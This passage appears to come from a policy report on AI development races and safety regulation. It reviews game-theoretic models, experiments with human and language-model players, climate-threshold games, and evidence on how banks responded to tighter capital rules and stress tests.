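Gan applies these results to the White House Accord, which covers safety controls and audits but not speed. In the model, the Accord does not slow the race because each company benefits as much as before from arriving early. It could still reduce the risk by getting companies to do more safety work. If its audits made safety research more productive, companies would go faster, which would cancel between 26% and 34% of the safety gain. Turning the Accord into law would not change this, because companies could still choose their own speed. Gan did not model how well the audits would work.

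### How far to trust the numbers

Gan's scenario takes its 18-month takeoff and 75% chance of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then assumes that racing developers would put 50% of their compute into research, chooses κ to produce that result, and so infers how strongly the market must reward them for racing this hard.

The speed limit matters less if the danger is lower. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the best common limit reduces it to 3.8%, a drop of 21 percentage points instead of 69. A racing developer then needs a hazard reduction of only 1.7% a month to accept delay. If racing carries less than about a 12% chance of catastrophe, no value of κ makes developers settle on a 50% research share. The model also fails to reproduce that share if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months. If κ is instead held at 0.075, developers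 facing a 9- or 12-month takeoff put 95% of their compute into research.

Gan's model leaves revenue from customers out of developers' payoffs, which is a more serious problem for the safety result. In the main case, developers use 45% of their compute to serve customers. When the safety share rises to 25%, they stop serving customers and move all the remaining compute into research, and the lost sales don't reduce their payoffs. A company that needs sales to pay for its data centres could not do that, so the model probably exaggerates how much developers would offset a safety rule this way.

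The same assumption makes it unclear whether the safety requirement would constrain developers. Gan acknowledges that a developer free to choose its safety share would move its customer compute into safety, since that compute earns it nothing. It might then exceed the 25% requirement voluntarily. The model avoids this by fixing the safety share, so developers start out less safe than they would choose to be given their payoffs.

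Fixing the safety share also restricts what the model can show about compute requirements. Real developers under a speed limit might cut their safety work or look for algorithms that get more capability from the same compute. The developers in Gan's model can do neither, so the fall to 6% depends on nobody offsetting the limit.

The model does not cover correlated failure. It adds up the developers' hazards, with no shared flaw that could make two of them fail together. It also assumes that one catastrophe destroys everything, so a second adds no harm (K = 1 in the earlier two-developer example).

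### More developers, or smaller ones

Tightening the rules may also change the number of developers, for instance if smaller companies can't afford to comply. In Gan's model, the race is slower with fewer developers. To accept a month's delay, a developer demands a hazard reduction of 5.0% when there are two developers, 8.3% when there are three and 10.6% when there are four. Research shares rise from 11% to 50% to 95% over the same range.

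These figures are based on the assumption that adding a developer does not in itself increase the industry's hazard. If each new developer adds its own hazard, research shares can fall as the number of developers grows, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also found that fragmentation makes the race more dangerous. In their model, firms compete to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first and divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they put more of it into speed and less into safety. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative.

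In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on what they call conditional doom risk reverses at the critical market size. A rule that cut every firm's total resources would therefore delay AGI, but on one side of that size it would also raise the risk. Gan's limit, by contrast, restricts only capability research and leaves the safety share alone. The difference suggests that a regulator should check whether a compute limit also takes computing power away from safety work.

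### A floor that lowers safety

Offsetting can occur through changes in safety work as well as speed. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) showed how a safety requirement on one firm can lead another to do less safety work. In their simplest model, an upstream developer builds a general-purpose AI model with safety level u. A downstream firm then adapts the model for a particular use and raises its safety to a final level, s. The firms share the revenue, which is proportional to s, and each pays for its own safety work.

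For example, suppose the revenue is 2s and the firms split it equally. The upstream developer's safety work costs u² and the downstream firm's costs (s − u)². Their payoffs are then

upstream: s − u²; downstream: s − (s − u)².

Without a rule, each firm adds 0.5 units of safety, because beyond that point another unit would cost it more than the 1 it earns. The finished product has a safety level of 1.0, and each firm earns 0.75.

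Now the regulator requires the downstream firm to deliver a safety level of at least 0.9. The upstream developer can stop investing in safety, because the downstream firm has to reach 0.9 anyway. The downstream firm makes the entire investment and still earns a small profit, 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09. The upstream developer's payoff rises to 0.9, and the product's safety falls from 1.0 to 0.9.

| Rule | Upstream safety work | Final safety | Upstream payoff | Downstream payoff |
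|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Downstream floor of 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Downstream floor of 1.2 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| Upstream floor of 0.6, downstream floor of 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

A floor of 1.2 does raise safety to 1.2. The downstream firm would lose money if it did all the work itself, so the upstream developer does just enough of it to keep the firm in business.

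In this example, downstream floors between 0.75 and 1.0 reduce safety. Below 0.75, the upstream developer earns more by carrying on as before. Above 1.0, the finished product has to be safer than it was without a rule. A regulator that raised the floor from 0.7 to 0.8 would lower safety from 1.0 to 0.8, and would need a floor above 1.0 to raise safety beyond its original level.

A floor can therefore do damage even when the product already exceeds it. Here the product exceeded 0.9 before the regulator required it, but the rule guaranteed the upstream developer that someone else would make up for the work it left undone.

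The same floor can also be weak for one firm and strict for another. Laufer and colleagues give a larger example with three downstream firms and products that differ in performance as well as safety. A downstream floor of 1.2 lowers safety in two of the three uses, where the products would have exceeded 1.2 without the rule.

Regulating both firms avoids the problem. With an upstream floor of 0.5, the upstream developer has to keep doing the work it did before, and a downstream floor of 0.9 no longer reduces safety. As the last row of the table shows, slightly higher floors for both can leave both firms better off than no rule would. Each firm gains from the other's extra safety work, but neither could trust the other to do it without a rule.

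Laufer and colleagues proved that whenever both firms get a share of the revenue, some downstream floor backfires. The proof assumes that the cost of safety work rises with the square of the amount done. The model also assumes that customers pay for safety. If much of the harm falls on outsiders instead, developers may already do little safety work, so they would have less to cut in response to a weak floor.

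The model has only one supply chain and no competing developers. If several upstream developers supplied firms subject to the same weak minimum safety standard, each would have the same reason to cut its safety work, so they would take risks in parallel. A rule on frontier developers themselves creates this problem only if they can rely on someone further down the chain to fix what they leave undone.

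### When developers restrain each other

In Gan's model, developers choose a research share once and keep to it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time and respond to each other. This second model has no regulator, but it suggests how a safety rule could support restraint or undermine it.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), while a safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, which is less than 1. The firms face no danger while the more capable one stays at or below the threshold. If it goes above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. *Pacing* means staying exactly at the threshold as it rises.

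A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. Profits grow at the rate α − β if both firms race, and at the lower rate g(α − β) if both pace.

In the simplest case, any position above the threshold carries the same hazard λ. If the firms start level at the threshold and discount future profits at a rate r, each unit of current profit is worth

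pacing: 1/[r − g(α − β)]; racing: 1/[r − (α − β) + λ].

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β). Below that cutoff, either firm would abandon a joint pause, so permanent pacing is not stable. Between that cutoff and a second one at (1 − g)α, pacing and racing are both stable. Both firms would prefer to pace, but neither wants to slow down if it expects the other to keep racing. Above the second cutoff, racing is no longer stable, because the danger is so great that a firm would do better to slow down for a while even if its rival always races.

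Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain because firms give up less growth by waiting for safety. With α = 2, β = 1 and a hazard of 0.3, only racing is stable if safety advances at half the firms' top speed. At 0.8 of top speed, racing and pacing are both stable, and at 0.9 only pacing is. Racing can remain stable even when safety advances very fast if the risk rises only gradually above the threshold.

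This seems to contradict Gan's model, in which developers speed up when safety research becomes more productive. But in Gan's model, a developer can't reward a rival for holding back or punish it for racing, and there is no safe level of capability that developers could keep to. Fudenberg and Koh's model has a safe level, which rises as safety improves, so developers can go faster without taking any more risk.

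Better safeguards can have the opposite effect if they make it less dangerous to be above the threshold but don't make the threshold rise any faster. For example, suppose g = 0.5 and r = 3, so that pacing is worth 0.400, and the safeguards reduce the hazard from 0.6 to 0.4.

- At a hazard of 0.6, racing is worth 0.385, so pacing can last.
- At a hazard of 0.4, racing is worth 0.417, so pacing breaks down.

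The safeguards would raise the chance of disaster in each unit of time from zero to 33% if the firms had been pacing, but would cut it from 45% to 33% if they had already been racing.

This is an inference from Fudenberg and Koh's result that greater danger favours pacing, and they do not test such a rule. It is also the clearest way in these models for a safety requirement on all developers to increase total risk, because fear of disaster had been holding them back. It matters only if developers are already restraining each other. Developers in the model care only about their own lost profits, so developers that also cared about harm to others would be more willing to pace.

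Fudenberg and Koh also examined what happens when firms can hide their progress. They assumed that a new model becomes visible, and starts to earn money and create risk, only after a fixed delay. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing lasts only if this delay is short enough, because a longer delay lets a firm secretly speed up and build a lead before its rival notices and responds.

Requiring longer testing before release could lengthen that delay. Each released model would be safer, but rivals would have to guess for longer about what a developer has built internally. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could commit to revealing their internal progress, for example through outside evaluators who work inside the company. If a regulator required this alongside longer tests, releases could come later without prolonging secrecy.

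## Experiments on risk-taking in races

The models of how AI developers behave assume that a company works out its best choice, given what its rivals will do, and then makes it. Experiments can test whether people behave this way when their choices affect how much money they win. The players are members of the public or students competing for small sums, so the results are better evidence about how people respond to incentives than about how a company's board would decide.

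Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran the experiment closest to a race between developers, reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired people recruited online and asked each to act for a company racing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid 1.4 points more per round, whatever the rival did. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so neither player knew when the race would end. When it ended, the player who had moved further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

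A player that chose Unsafe and won the race could suffer a setback that wiped out all its own earnings from the race. The chance of this was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, a winner that played Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything. Losers did not face this risk. Fernández Domingos and Han ran the game with maximum risks of 10%, 60% and 90%, and changed nothing else.

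### A heavier penalty in the same race

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and that people's appetite for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, would predict how often they played Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. The table compares the observed choices, from 338 participants and 2,888 decisions, with the points a player could expect if both players stuck to one choice throughout.

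| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Observed share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 56.4% |

When the maximum risk is 10%, a player earns more by playing Unsafe whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, a player does best by matching its rival, so a player who expects the rival to play Unsafe will prefer Unsafe too, even though both would earn far more if both played Safe. Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% greatly reduces what two Unsafe players earn but does not change this pattern. The risk would have to exceed about 92% before Safe became the better reply to a rival that always plays Unsafe.

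That explanation is incomplete, because players could also switch strategies during the race. At 90% risk, the best reply to a rival that always plays Unsafe is to play Safe once and Unsafe from then on. A player who does this finishes half a step behind, avoids the setback by losing, and can expect 16.6 points instead of 6.8. Fernández Domingos and Han built a model in which successful strategies spread by imitation. When success strongly determines what people copy, the model predicts that Unsafe play falls almost to zero at the highest risk. In the experiment it stayed above half, which is a reason to be cautious about any model that relies on developers calculating this precisely.

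The penalty could still have had an effect between 60% and 90%, even though the experiment found no difference. A calculation from the reported test suggests that the data are compatible with a true difference of up to about six percentage points in either direction. That range is probably slightly wider because paired players influenced each other. The drop of about eight points between 10% and 60% is also hard to interpret, because Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% version later, after seeing how people had played the other two, and recruited a different mix of people for it. South Africans made up 69% of its players but only 23% of those in the 60% version. The drop was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

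The nearest regulatory equivalent is a larger fine or greater liability that leaves the prize for winning unchanged. The experiment suggests that such a penalty may change behaviour less than its size implies. It gives no sign that a heavier penalty makes people take more risk, but participants could take only one kind of risk, so it could hardly have detected offsetting. Participants also did not have to meet any safety requirement. A requirement that removed the Unsafe option or slowed both players equally would be a different intervention from a penalty.

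Within pairs, the winner's and the loser's rates of Unsafe play were positively correlated, and the correlation was stronger at higher maximum risk. The payoffs may explain this, since matching the rival is advantageous at 60% and 90% but not at 10%. But some of the correlation would arise even if players chose independently. Unsafe choices put a player ahead, so the winner is always the one who made more of them, and sorting pairs of numbers into a larger and a smaller one tends to make them correlated. If two players' rates were independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the correlation after sorting would be 0.5. Fernández Domingos and Han did not test whether the increase with risk was larger than chance would produce.

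The game can't show correlated failure, because two players can both suffer a setback only if they tie. It also has no regulator who might be lenient. An experiment on joint leniency would need players who can fail together and a rescue that depends on how many of them fail. None of the experiments described here has that design or varies a safety rule. Laboratory research on bailouts and herding was not checked for this report and may already include such a test.

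### Matching a rival and falling behind

After the registered predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for what did predict Unsafe play. The most consistent pattern was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In their main regression, a player who chose Safe in the last round and would otherwise have a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe has about a 65% chance if the rival has just played Unsafe. In the model they had registered in advance, the chance is about 57%, and the effect is not quite significant at the 5% level (p = 0.057). The registered model gives each pair its own baseline, so some of the larger effect in the main regression may come from pairs that played Unsafe often without either player reacting to the other.

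The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the regression left out players' first-round choices. For players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, a lead was associated with slightly more Unsafe play. A lead was also associated with more Unsafe play in the simpler regressions, which estimated a single effect of position for everyone.

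The penalty rule may also explain some of the effect. A player who is too far behind to win can play Unsafe without risking a setback and earn an extra 1.4 points each round. But a developer that falls behind can still cause an accident and be held liable for it.

These exploratory findings are useful for deciding what to test next. The researchers chose them after seeing the data, and each player's last move depended on everything both players had done before, so the regressions don't isolate the effect of one unsafe choice. A new experiment could isolate it by randomly assigning rivals' moves or starting positions. If the reaction to rivals holds up, it would support the theoretical race models in one respect, since a rule that stopped one player from racing would also lead the other to take fewer risks. Without such a rule, one player's risk-taking could lead the other to take more risks.

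### Language models as players

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same race with the original rules and payoffs, but with AI language models in place of people. Fernández Domingos and Han are among the co-authors. Before each choice, a model received a written description of the game so far, including both companies' progress and last moves. The main comparison covers the first five rounds of 60 sequences of play from each of seven models.

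| Player | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash and Flash-Lite models | 73% to 83% |

The models differed from one another far more than people's average choices differed across the three risk levels. They also responded differently to the penalty. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 12% to 15% of the time at every risk level, while Gemini 3 Flash went from 100% at the lowest risk to 54% at the highest. Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Pham and colleagues found that a rival's last move was the best predictor of people's choices and of Claude Sonnet 5's, but it barely predicted GPT-5-nano's.

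Most of the models played much more uniformly than people did. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of play into eleven common patterns and found human games in every one. All of Claude Opus 5's games fell into two patterns, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. GPT-5.4-nano was the exception, since half of its games fitted none of the eleven.

This uniformity is weak evidence that AI developers will behave alike, because sixty games by one model are repeated samples from a single system rather than the decisions of sixty companies. The models' choices also depended heavily on wording. Pham and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt describing how willing the company's executive was to take risks. Changing it from the most cautious description to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. By contrast, people's measured appetite for risk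 had almost no relation to how they played.

The models may not have understood the game either. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. They did not give the same test to the seven models in the main comparison, some of which may have done much better.

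In further games, two of the models raced in groups of three, four and five. Neither took steadily more risks as the group grew. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. This is only weak evidence against Gan's finding that developers race harder when there are more of them, because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt.

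### When everyone shares the danger

In both race experiments, a setback hurts only the player who suffers it. Games that researchers designed with climate change in mind better reflect shared systemic risk. In these games, a group has to contribute enough money to avoid a danger, and every member loses if the group falls short.

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced the game. As *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes it, six players each received €40 and could contribute €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. If the group collected €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it didn't, they all lost that money with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the version.

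A player who contributes a fair share of €20 keeps the other €20 if the group succeeds. If nobody contributes, each player keeps an average of €36 at a 10% risk, €20 at 50% and €4 at 90%. Cooperation is therefore clearly better for everyone only at 90%, and even then only about half the groups reached the target.

Those groups knew exactly how much they needed. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested what happens when the target is uncertain. In their game, ten players could each buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few, each player lost €15. The required number was either exactly 150 or a random number from a range centred on 150. Players could announce a group target and make non-binding pledges.

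The group has to buy expensive chips to reach 150. When the target is uncertain, one more chip reduces the chance of a €15 loss by one divided by the width of the target's range. If the range is 140 to 160, that reduction is worth €15 ÷ 20 = €0.75 to the buyer. Every chip also pays €0.05, so a chip that costs €1 is worth €0.80.

| Chips required | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss |
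|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it completes the target | 80% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0% |

Cooperation failed completely wherever a chip was worth less to its buyer than the €1 it cost. A chip was worth ten times as much to the group as to its buyer, so the group would have gained from buying more even in the widest range. Each version had only ten groups, but the results follow the incentives closely. The important uncertainty is about where the danger begins. An earlier experiment, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, found that groups still cooperated when they were unsure only about how much damage crossing the threshold would do.

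Later evidence suggests that uncertainty does less harm when people play repeatedly and can watch each other. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, gave 240 people a ten-round game much like the 2008 one. Players lost 90% of their remaining money if their group fell short of the target. When groups knew that the target was $120, 90% of them reached it. When they knew only that it was between $0 and $240, 30% of groups contributed at least $120. Some of the groups facing uncertainty received an unexpected warning halfway through. A warning that narrowed the range to $84–$156 made little difference, with 40% of groups reaching $120. A warning that narrowed it to $108–$132 significantly raised contributions in the second half, and 70% of groups reached $120, although with ten groups per version the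 increase from 30% could be chance.

These results matter for Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which two firms can hold each other to a safe pace because both know where the danger begins. Frontier developers don't know where it begins and can't attach reliable probabilities to it. Studies disagree on whether unknown probabilities make cooperation even harder, according to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*. A regulator could give developers a definite line to coordinate on, such as a capability level above which stronger safeguards are required. But the players in these games had good reason to believe that crossing the line would cost them money, so a legal threshold would have the same effect only if developers believed that it marked a real danger or that the regulator would enforce it.

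A clear threshold can also lead everyone to stop at the same point. When groups in Hurlstone and colleagues' experiment knew the target was $120, they contributed $119 on average, which left no margin if the target had been wrong. After the narrow warning, a group would have been completely safe if each player had contributed $22, but only 20% of groups contributed that much. If a regulator set the threshold for AI developers too low, all the developers that had done just enough to meet it could be unsafe at the same time.

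## What banks and insurers did when their rules tightened

Banks make real decisions with large sums at stake, and their rules have tightened on known dates, but it is hard to work out what the same banks would have done under the old rules. As Mosk (2018) points out in *Bank Response to Higher Capital Requirements*, capital requirements usually change for every bank in a region at once, which leaves no unaffected banks for comparison. Governments also tend to tighten rules after a crisis, when banks would be changing their behaviour anyway. The most useful studies therefore look at rules that covered some banks but not other, similar ones.

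The evidence here comes almost entirely from banks. Insurers appear only in a comparison group in one study of American banks.

### Did banks take more of other risks?

Regulators usually compare a bank's capital with its *risk-weighted assets*. A loan with a weight of 100% counts in full, one with a weight of 20% counts at a fifth of its value, and an asset with a weight of zero doesn't count. A bank that needs a higher capital ratio can either add capital or reduce its risk-weighted assets.

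In 2011 the European Banking Authority (EBA) told some banks to reach a capital ratio of 9% by June 2012. It chose the largest banks in each country until it had covered half of that country's banking sector. A bank chosen in a small country could therefore be the same size as one left out in a big country. *Banks Response to Higher Capital Requirements* (Gropp, Mosk and colleagues, 2019) used this overlap to compare similar banks that were and were not chosen.

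The selected banks raised their capital ratios by 1.9 percentage points more than the other banks, according to Mosk's summary of the study. Both groups increased their capital by 19%, so the difference came from risk-weighted assets, which the selected banks reduced mainly by lending less to companies and households. Their supply of syndicated loans, which several banks make together, fell by 17 percentage points relative to the other banks. At firms that depended heavily on the selected banks, investment growth was 6 percentage points lower and sales growth 5 points lower than at other firms.

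The banks responded to the stricter rule in parallel, but by shrinking their exposure rather than looking for new risks. The harm came from many banks cutting credit at once. Mosk attributes this harm partly to how the EBA wrote the rule, since a bank could meet a target ratio by lending less. In the American stress test of 2009, regulators instead told banks how much new capital to raise, so banks could not comply by lending less.

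*Supranational Rules, National Discretion* (Gropp, Mosk and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up study of the same exercise, found that banks also complied by using discretion in how they calculated regulatory capital. They reported more of it without a matching rise in the equity on their balance sheets or a fall in their risk. They did this more in countries where credit was expected to tighten, which Gropp and colleagues took as a sign that national authorities were lenient with their own banks. This is some of the most direct evidence here of joint leniency, although it concerns how authorities applied the rule rather than whether banks had counted on leniency beforehand. A rule requiring AI developers to spend a set share of their research budget on safety would encourage similar accounting, because developers could relabel existing work as safety research.

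The evidence that stricter rules led banks to buy riskier assets is weaker. Lundtofte and Nielsen (2018), in *The Effect of Stricter Capital Regulation on Banks' Risk-Taking*, studied American banks from 2002 to 2014. They measured the share of each bank's risky assets that carried the highest risk weight, 100%, rather than 20% or 50%. This share averaged 60%. It was about 1 percentage point higher after the international standard-setter for banks released its Basel II rules in 2004, or 0.75 points higher if the analysis includes the financial crisis.

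Lundtofte and Nielsen controlled for loan yields, default rates and features of each bank, but they had no comparison group of banks that were not subject to Basel II. The years after 2004 were also a lending boom, when banks tend to take more risk anyway. Basel II kept the minimum capital ratio at 8% but changed the risk weights to follow borrowers' actual risk more closely. Lundtofte and Nielsen treat this as a tightening because it left banks less room to exploit the old categories.

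They also found only five banks that the new rules had newly constrained. Those banks held 81% of their risky assets in the highest category, compared with a predicted 73%. Because the main regression covers about 600 banks, this 8-point gap at five of them would raise the average by less than 0.1 points, too little to explain most of the overall increase.

Taxes on bank borrowing provide better evidence of offsetting. *Voluntary Equity, Project Risk, and Capital Requirements* (Haufler and Lülfesmann, 2022) describes a 2019 study by Devereux and colleagues of levies in 14 European countries. Banks responded by funding themselves with more equity but also by choosing riskier assets, and their total risk hardly changed. A capital requirement might not have the same effect, because it sets a minimum level of equity, while a levy makes debt more expensive. Haufler and Lülfesmann also cite studies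 in which American banks took more risk after receiving government capital during the financial crisis. But being rescued could have encouraged those banks to expect another rescue.

A *stress test* estimates how much capital a bank would have left after a severe recession. *Gaming the Test* (Barbieri, Cuzzola and Halaj, 2025) compared banks in the EU-wide tests of 2021 and 2023 with similar banks outside them. The tested banks prepared by cutting their risk-weighted assets by about 5%, and the quarter of banks that went on to do worst had raised their capital ratios by as much as 2 percentage points beforehand. During the same period, banks' liquidity coverage ratio, which compares a bank's easily sold assets with the cash it might need during a month of stress, fell by 30%. The banks had improved the capital ratio that the test would examine while weakening their liquidity. Liquidity has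 its own legal minimum, however, so they only reduced their margin above it.

Other studies found that supervision made banks more cautious. Gandhi and Purnanandam (2021), in *United They Fall*, cite work showing that stress-tested American banks lent less to risky borrowers. Barbieri and colleagues cite European studies which found that tested banks shifted credit toward safer borrowers and that closer scrutiny during the tests reduced risk. The evidence doesn't show that banks generally offset stricter requirements by taking other risks. But they do look for the cheapest way to comply, and how much that harms the rest of the system depends on what the rule measures.

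### Did portfolios grow alike?

Every year since the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve has tested large American banks against a hypothetical recession that is the same for every bank. It uses its own model to estimate their losses and can stop a bank from paying dividends if the bank would have too little capital left. If a shared measure leads firms to take similar risks, these banks' risks should have become more alike under the tests.

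*The Impact of Regulatory Stress Tests on Bank Lending* (Bräuning and Fillat, 2020) studied 19 of the tested banks from late 2011 to the end of 2016. For each pair of banks, it added up the differences in how the two divided their assets between categories such as securities, company loans and household loans, so a smaller total meant more similar portfolios. Average similarity rose by about 6%, but changed little among large untested banks.

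The tested banks' business loans also became more alike, by about 10% when sorted by credit rating or region and 5% when sorted by industry. They did not become more alike in how long they lasted. Ratings and industries were inputs to the Federal Reserve's published method for estimating defaults, which fits the idea that banks were adjusting to the test. Region was not among the inputs that Bräuning and Fillat quote, so the increased similarity by region is harder to explain this way.

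Banks with poor test results tended to have unusual portfolios, which afterwards became more like those of the banks that had done well. Bräuning and Fillat compared loans from different banks to the same borrower to rule out a fall in the borrower's demand for credit as the explanation. Banks that had done badly cut the kinds of lending that lost most in the test scenario, but did not increase the kinds that did well. The single measure determined how banks changed their portfolios, and the penalty for a poor result gave the weaker banks more reason to change them.

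Each bank became more diversified while the group as a whole became more concentrated. Suppose one bank lends only in the north and another of the same size lends only in the south, so that their combined lending is split equally between the regions. If each then puts 60% in the north and 40% in the south, both are much more diversified, but their combined lending now leans north. Bräuning and Fillat caution that a more concentrated system isn't necessarily riskier, because banks may be concentrating on safer borrowers. But the published version of their study, *The Impact of Regulatory Stress Tests on Banks' Portfolio Similarity* (Bräuning and Fillat, 2025), reports that banks' contributions to systemic risk increased.

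Gandhi and Purnanandam looked at share prices instead of loans. After removing movements of the whole stock market, they calculated how closely each pair of American bank shares moved together. The average correlation was between 0.01 and 0.10 from 1987 to 2008 and between 0.10 and 0.15 from 2009 to 2013. By the end of 2019, six years after the first formal test under the new law, it had reached about 0.40. Other financial firms, including insurers and trading companies, did not depart from their earlier trend in this way.

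The correlation rose by 0.08 to 0.10 more among tested banks than among untested ones. That is only about a third of the overall increase, which suggests that something else was also making bank shares move together. Gandhi and Purnanandam argue that central banks' bond purchases, the growth of exchange-traded funds and other new banking rules could explain the extra increase among tested banks only if they had affected those banks differently, and only after 2013. Banks that failed a test also became more correlated with other tested banks afterwards, which is hard to attribute to market-wide changes.

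Their last analysis is the most relevant to offsetting. They constructed a source of risk that was statistically unrelated to the factors in the stress scenarios, such as house prices and corporate bonds. Stress-tested banks became more exposed to it than untested banks did. The stress tests may therefore have pushed banks toward the same unmeasured risk, which would be both offsetting and convergence.

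European stress tests, by contrast, made banks' portfolios less similar. Barbieri and colleagues found that the similarity between tested banks' portfolios and those of other banks fell by about 1% before the test and about 2% during and after it. The drop was largest for the weakest banks.

| Study | Tested banks | Comparison group | Change linked to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bräuning and Fillat | 19 American banks, 2011–2016 | Large untested banks | Portfolios about 6% more similar |
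| Gandhi and Purnanandam | American banks with over $10 billion in assets, data to 2020 | Untested banks and other firms | Share-price correlation up by an extra 0.08–0.10 |
| Barbieri and colleagues | 79 EU banks in 2021 and 95 in 2023 | Matched banks outside the tests | Portfolios about 2% less similar |

The design of the tests could explain the difference. European banks estimate their losses with their own models, within common constraints, and supervisors then question each bank's figures. The tests also have no explicit pass mark. Banks therefore have less reason to copy whichever portfolio does best in the regulator's model. If this is the explanation, it supports the earlier expectation that broad goals cause less convergence than specific rules.

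But the American studies compare banks before and after annual testing began, while the European one follows banks that had already been through earlier rounds. If the first European tests made banks more alike, the starting figures would already include that change. Even after matching, the tested European banks were also about 18 times as large, on average, as their counterparts. Results for loans in 2023 were mixed, with some temporary increases in similarity. The two portfolio studies use different measures, so the 6% and the 2% aren't comparable in size.

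None of these studies observed banks failing together, but an example shows how much the rise in correlation might matter. Suppose each of two banks has a 1% chance of failing because its return falls too low, and returns follow the bell curve. If the correlation between their returns rises from 0.15 to 0.40, the chance that both fail more than triples, from about 0.026% to 0.087%. But if stricter rules also cut each bank's chance of failure below about 0.44%, double failures become rarer than they were at the start. The American studies show that banks became more similar, but they don't measure how far the tests reduced each bank's risk of failure, so they don't show which effect was larger.

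### Did low capital charges draw banks into the same assets?

Shared risk weights might also lead banks to make the same choices. Suppose a bank has €8 of capital and €100 of risk-weighted assets, and a regulator raises the required ratio to 9%. The bank can comply by selling about €11 of loans weighted at 100%, but selling bonds weighted at zero would not raise its ratio. Every bank under the same weights therefore has a reason to cut heavily weighted assets first. The cuts in company and household lending that Gropp and colleagues found in 2011 fit this pattern, but they do not show that the banks moved together into any particular asset.

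Banks do not always have an incentive to favour the asset with the lowest risk weight. Lundtofte and Nielsen show that a constrained bank compares assets by dividing each one's extra return over a safe investment by its risk weight. In their data, low-risk assets yielded 3.6% on average and high-risk assets 6.0%, and Lundtofte and Nielsen assigned the low-risk group an average weight of 35%. If defaults are ignored, which group is more attractive to the bank depends on what the safe investment pays.

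| Return on the safe investment | Low-risk assets (weight 35%) | High-risk assets (weight 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.6 ÷ 0.35 = 7.4 | 5.0 ÷ 1 = 5.0 |
| 3% | 0.6 ÷ 0.35 = 1.7 | 3.0 ÷ 1 = 3.0 |

A stricter requirement pushes the bank's mix of risky assets toward the low-risk group when the safe investment pays 1%, but toward the high-risk group when it pays 3%. The same rule could therefore have opposite effects in different years, which is another reason to be careful about attributing the small rise after Basel II to stricter regulation. In both cases the bank may also move money out of risky assets altogether, so the bank as a whole doesn't necessarily become riskier when its mix of risky assets does.

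A weight that ignores real differences in risk creates a more obvious danger. Under the first Basel rules, a claim on a bank in any member country of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, carried a weight of 20% even if that bank was financially weak. Banks could earn more without needing more capital by choosing the riskiest claims in that category. Basel II reduced this opportunity by taking account of the borrower's credit risk. Raising the required ratio without correcting this flaw in the weights would have given banks more to gain from exploiting it.

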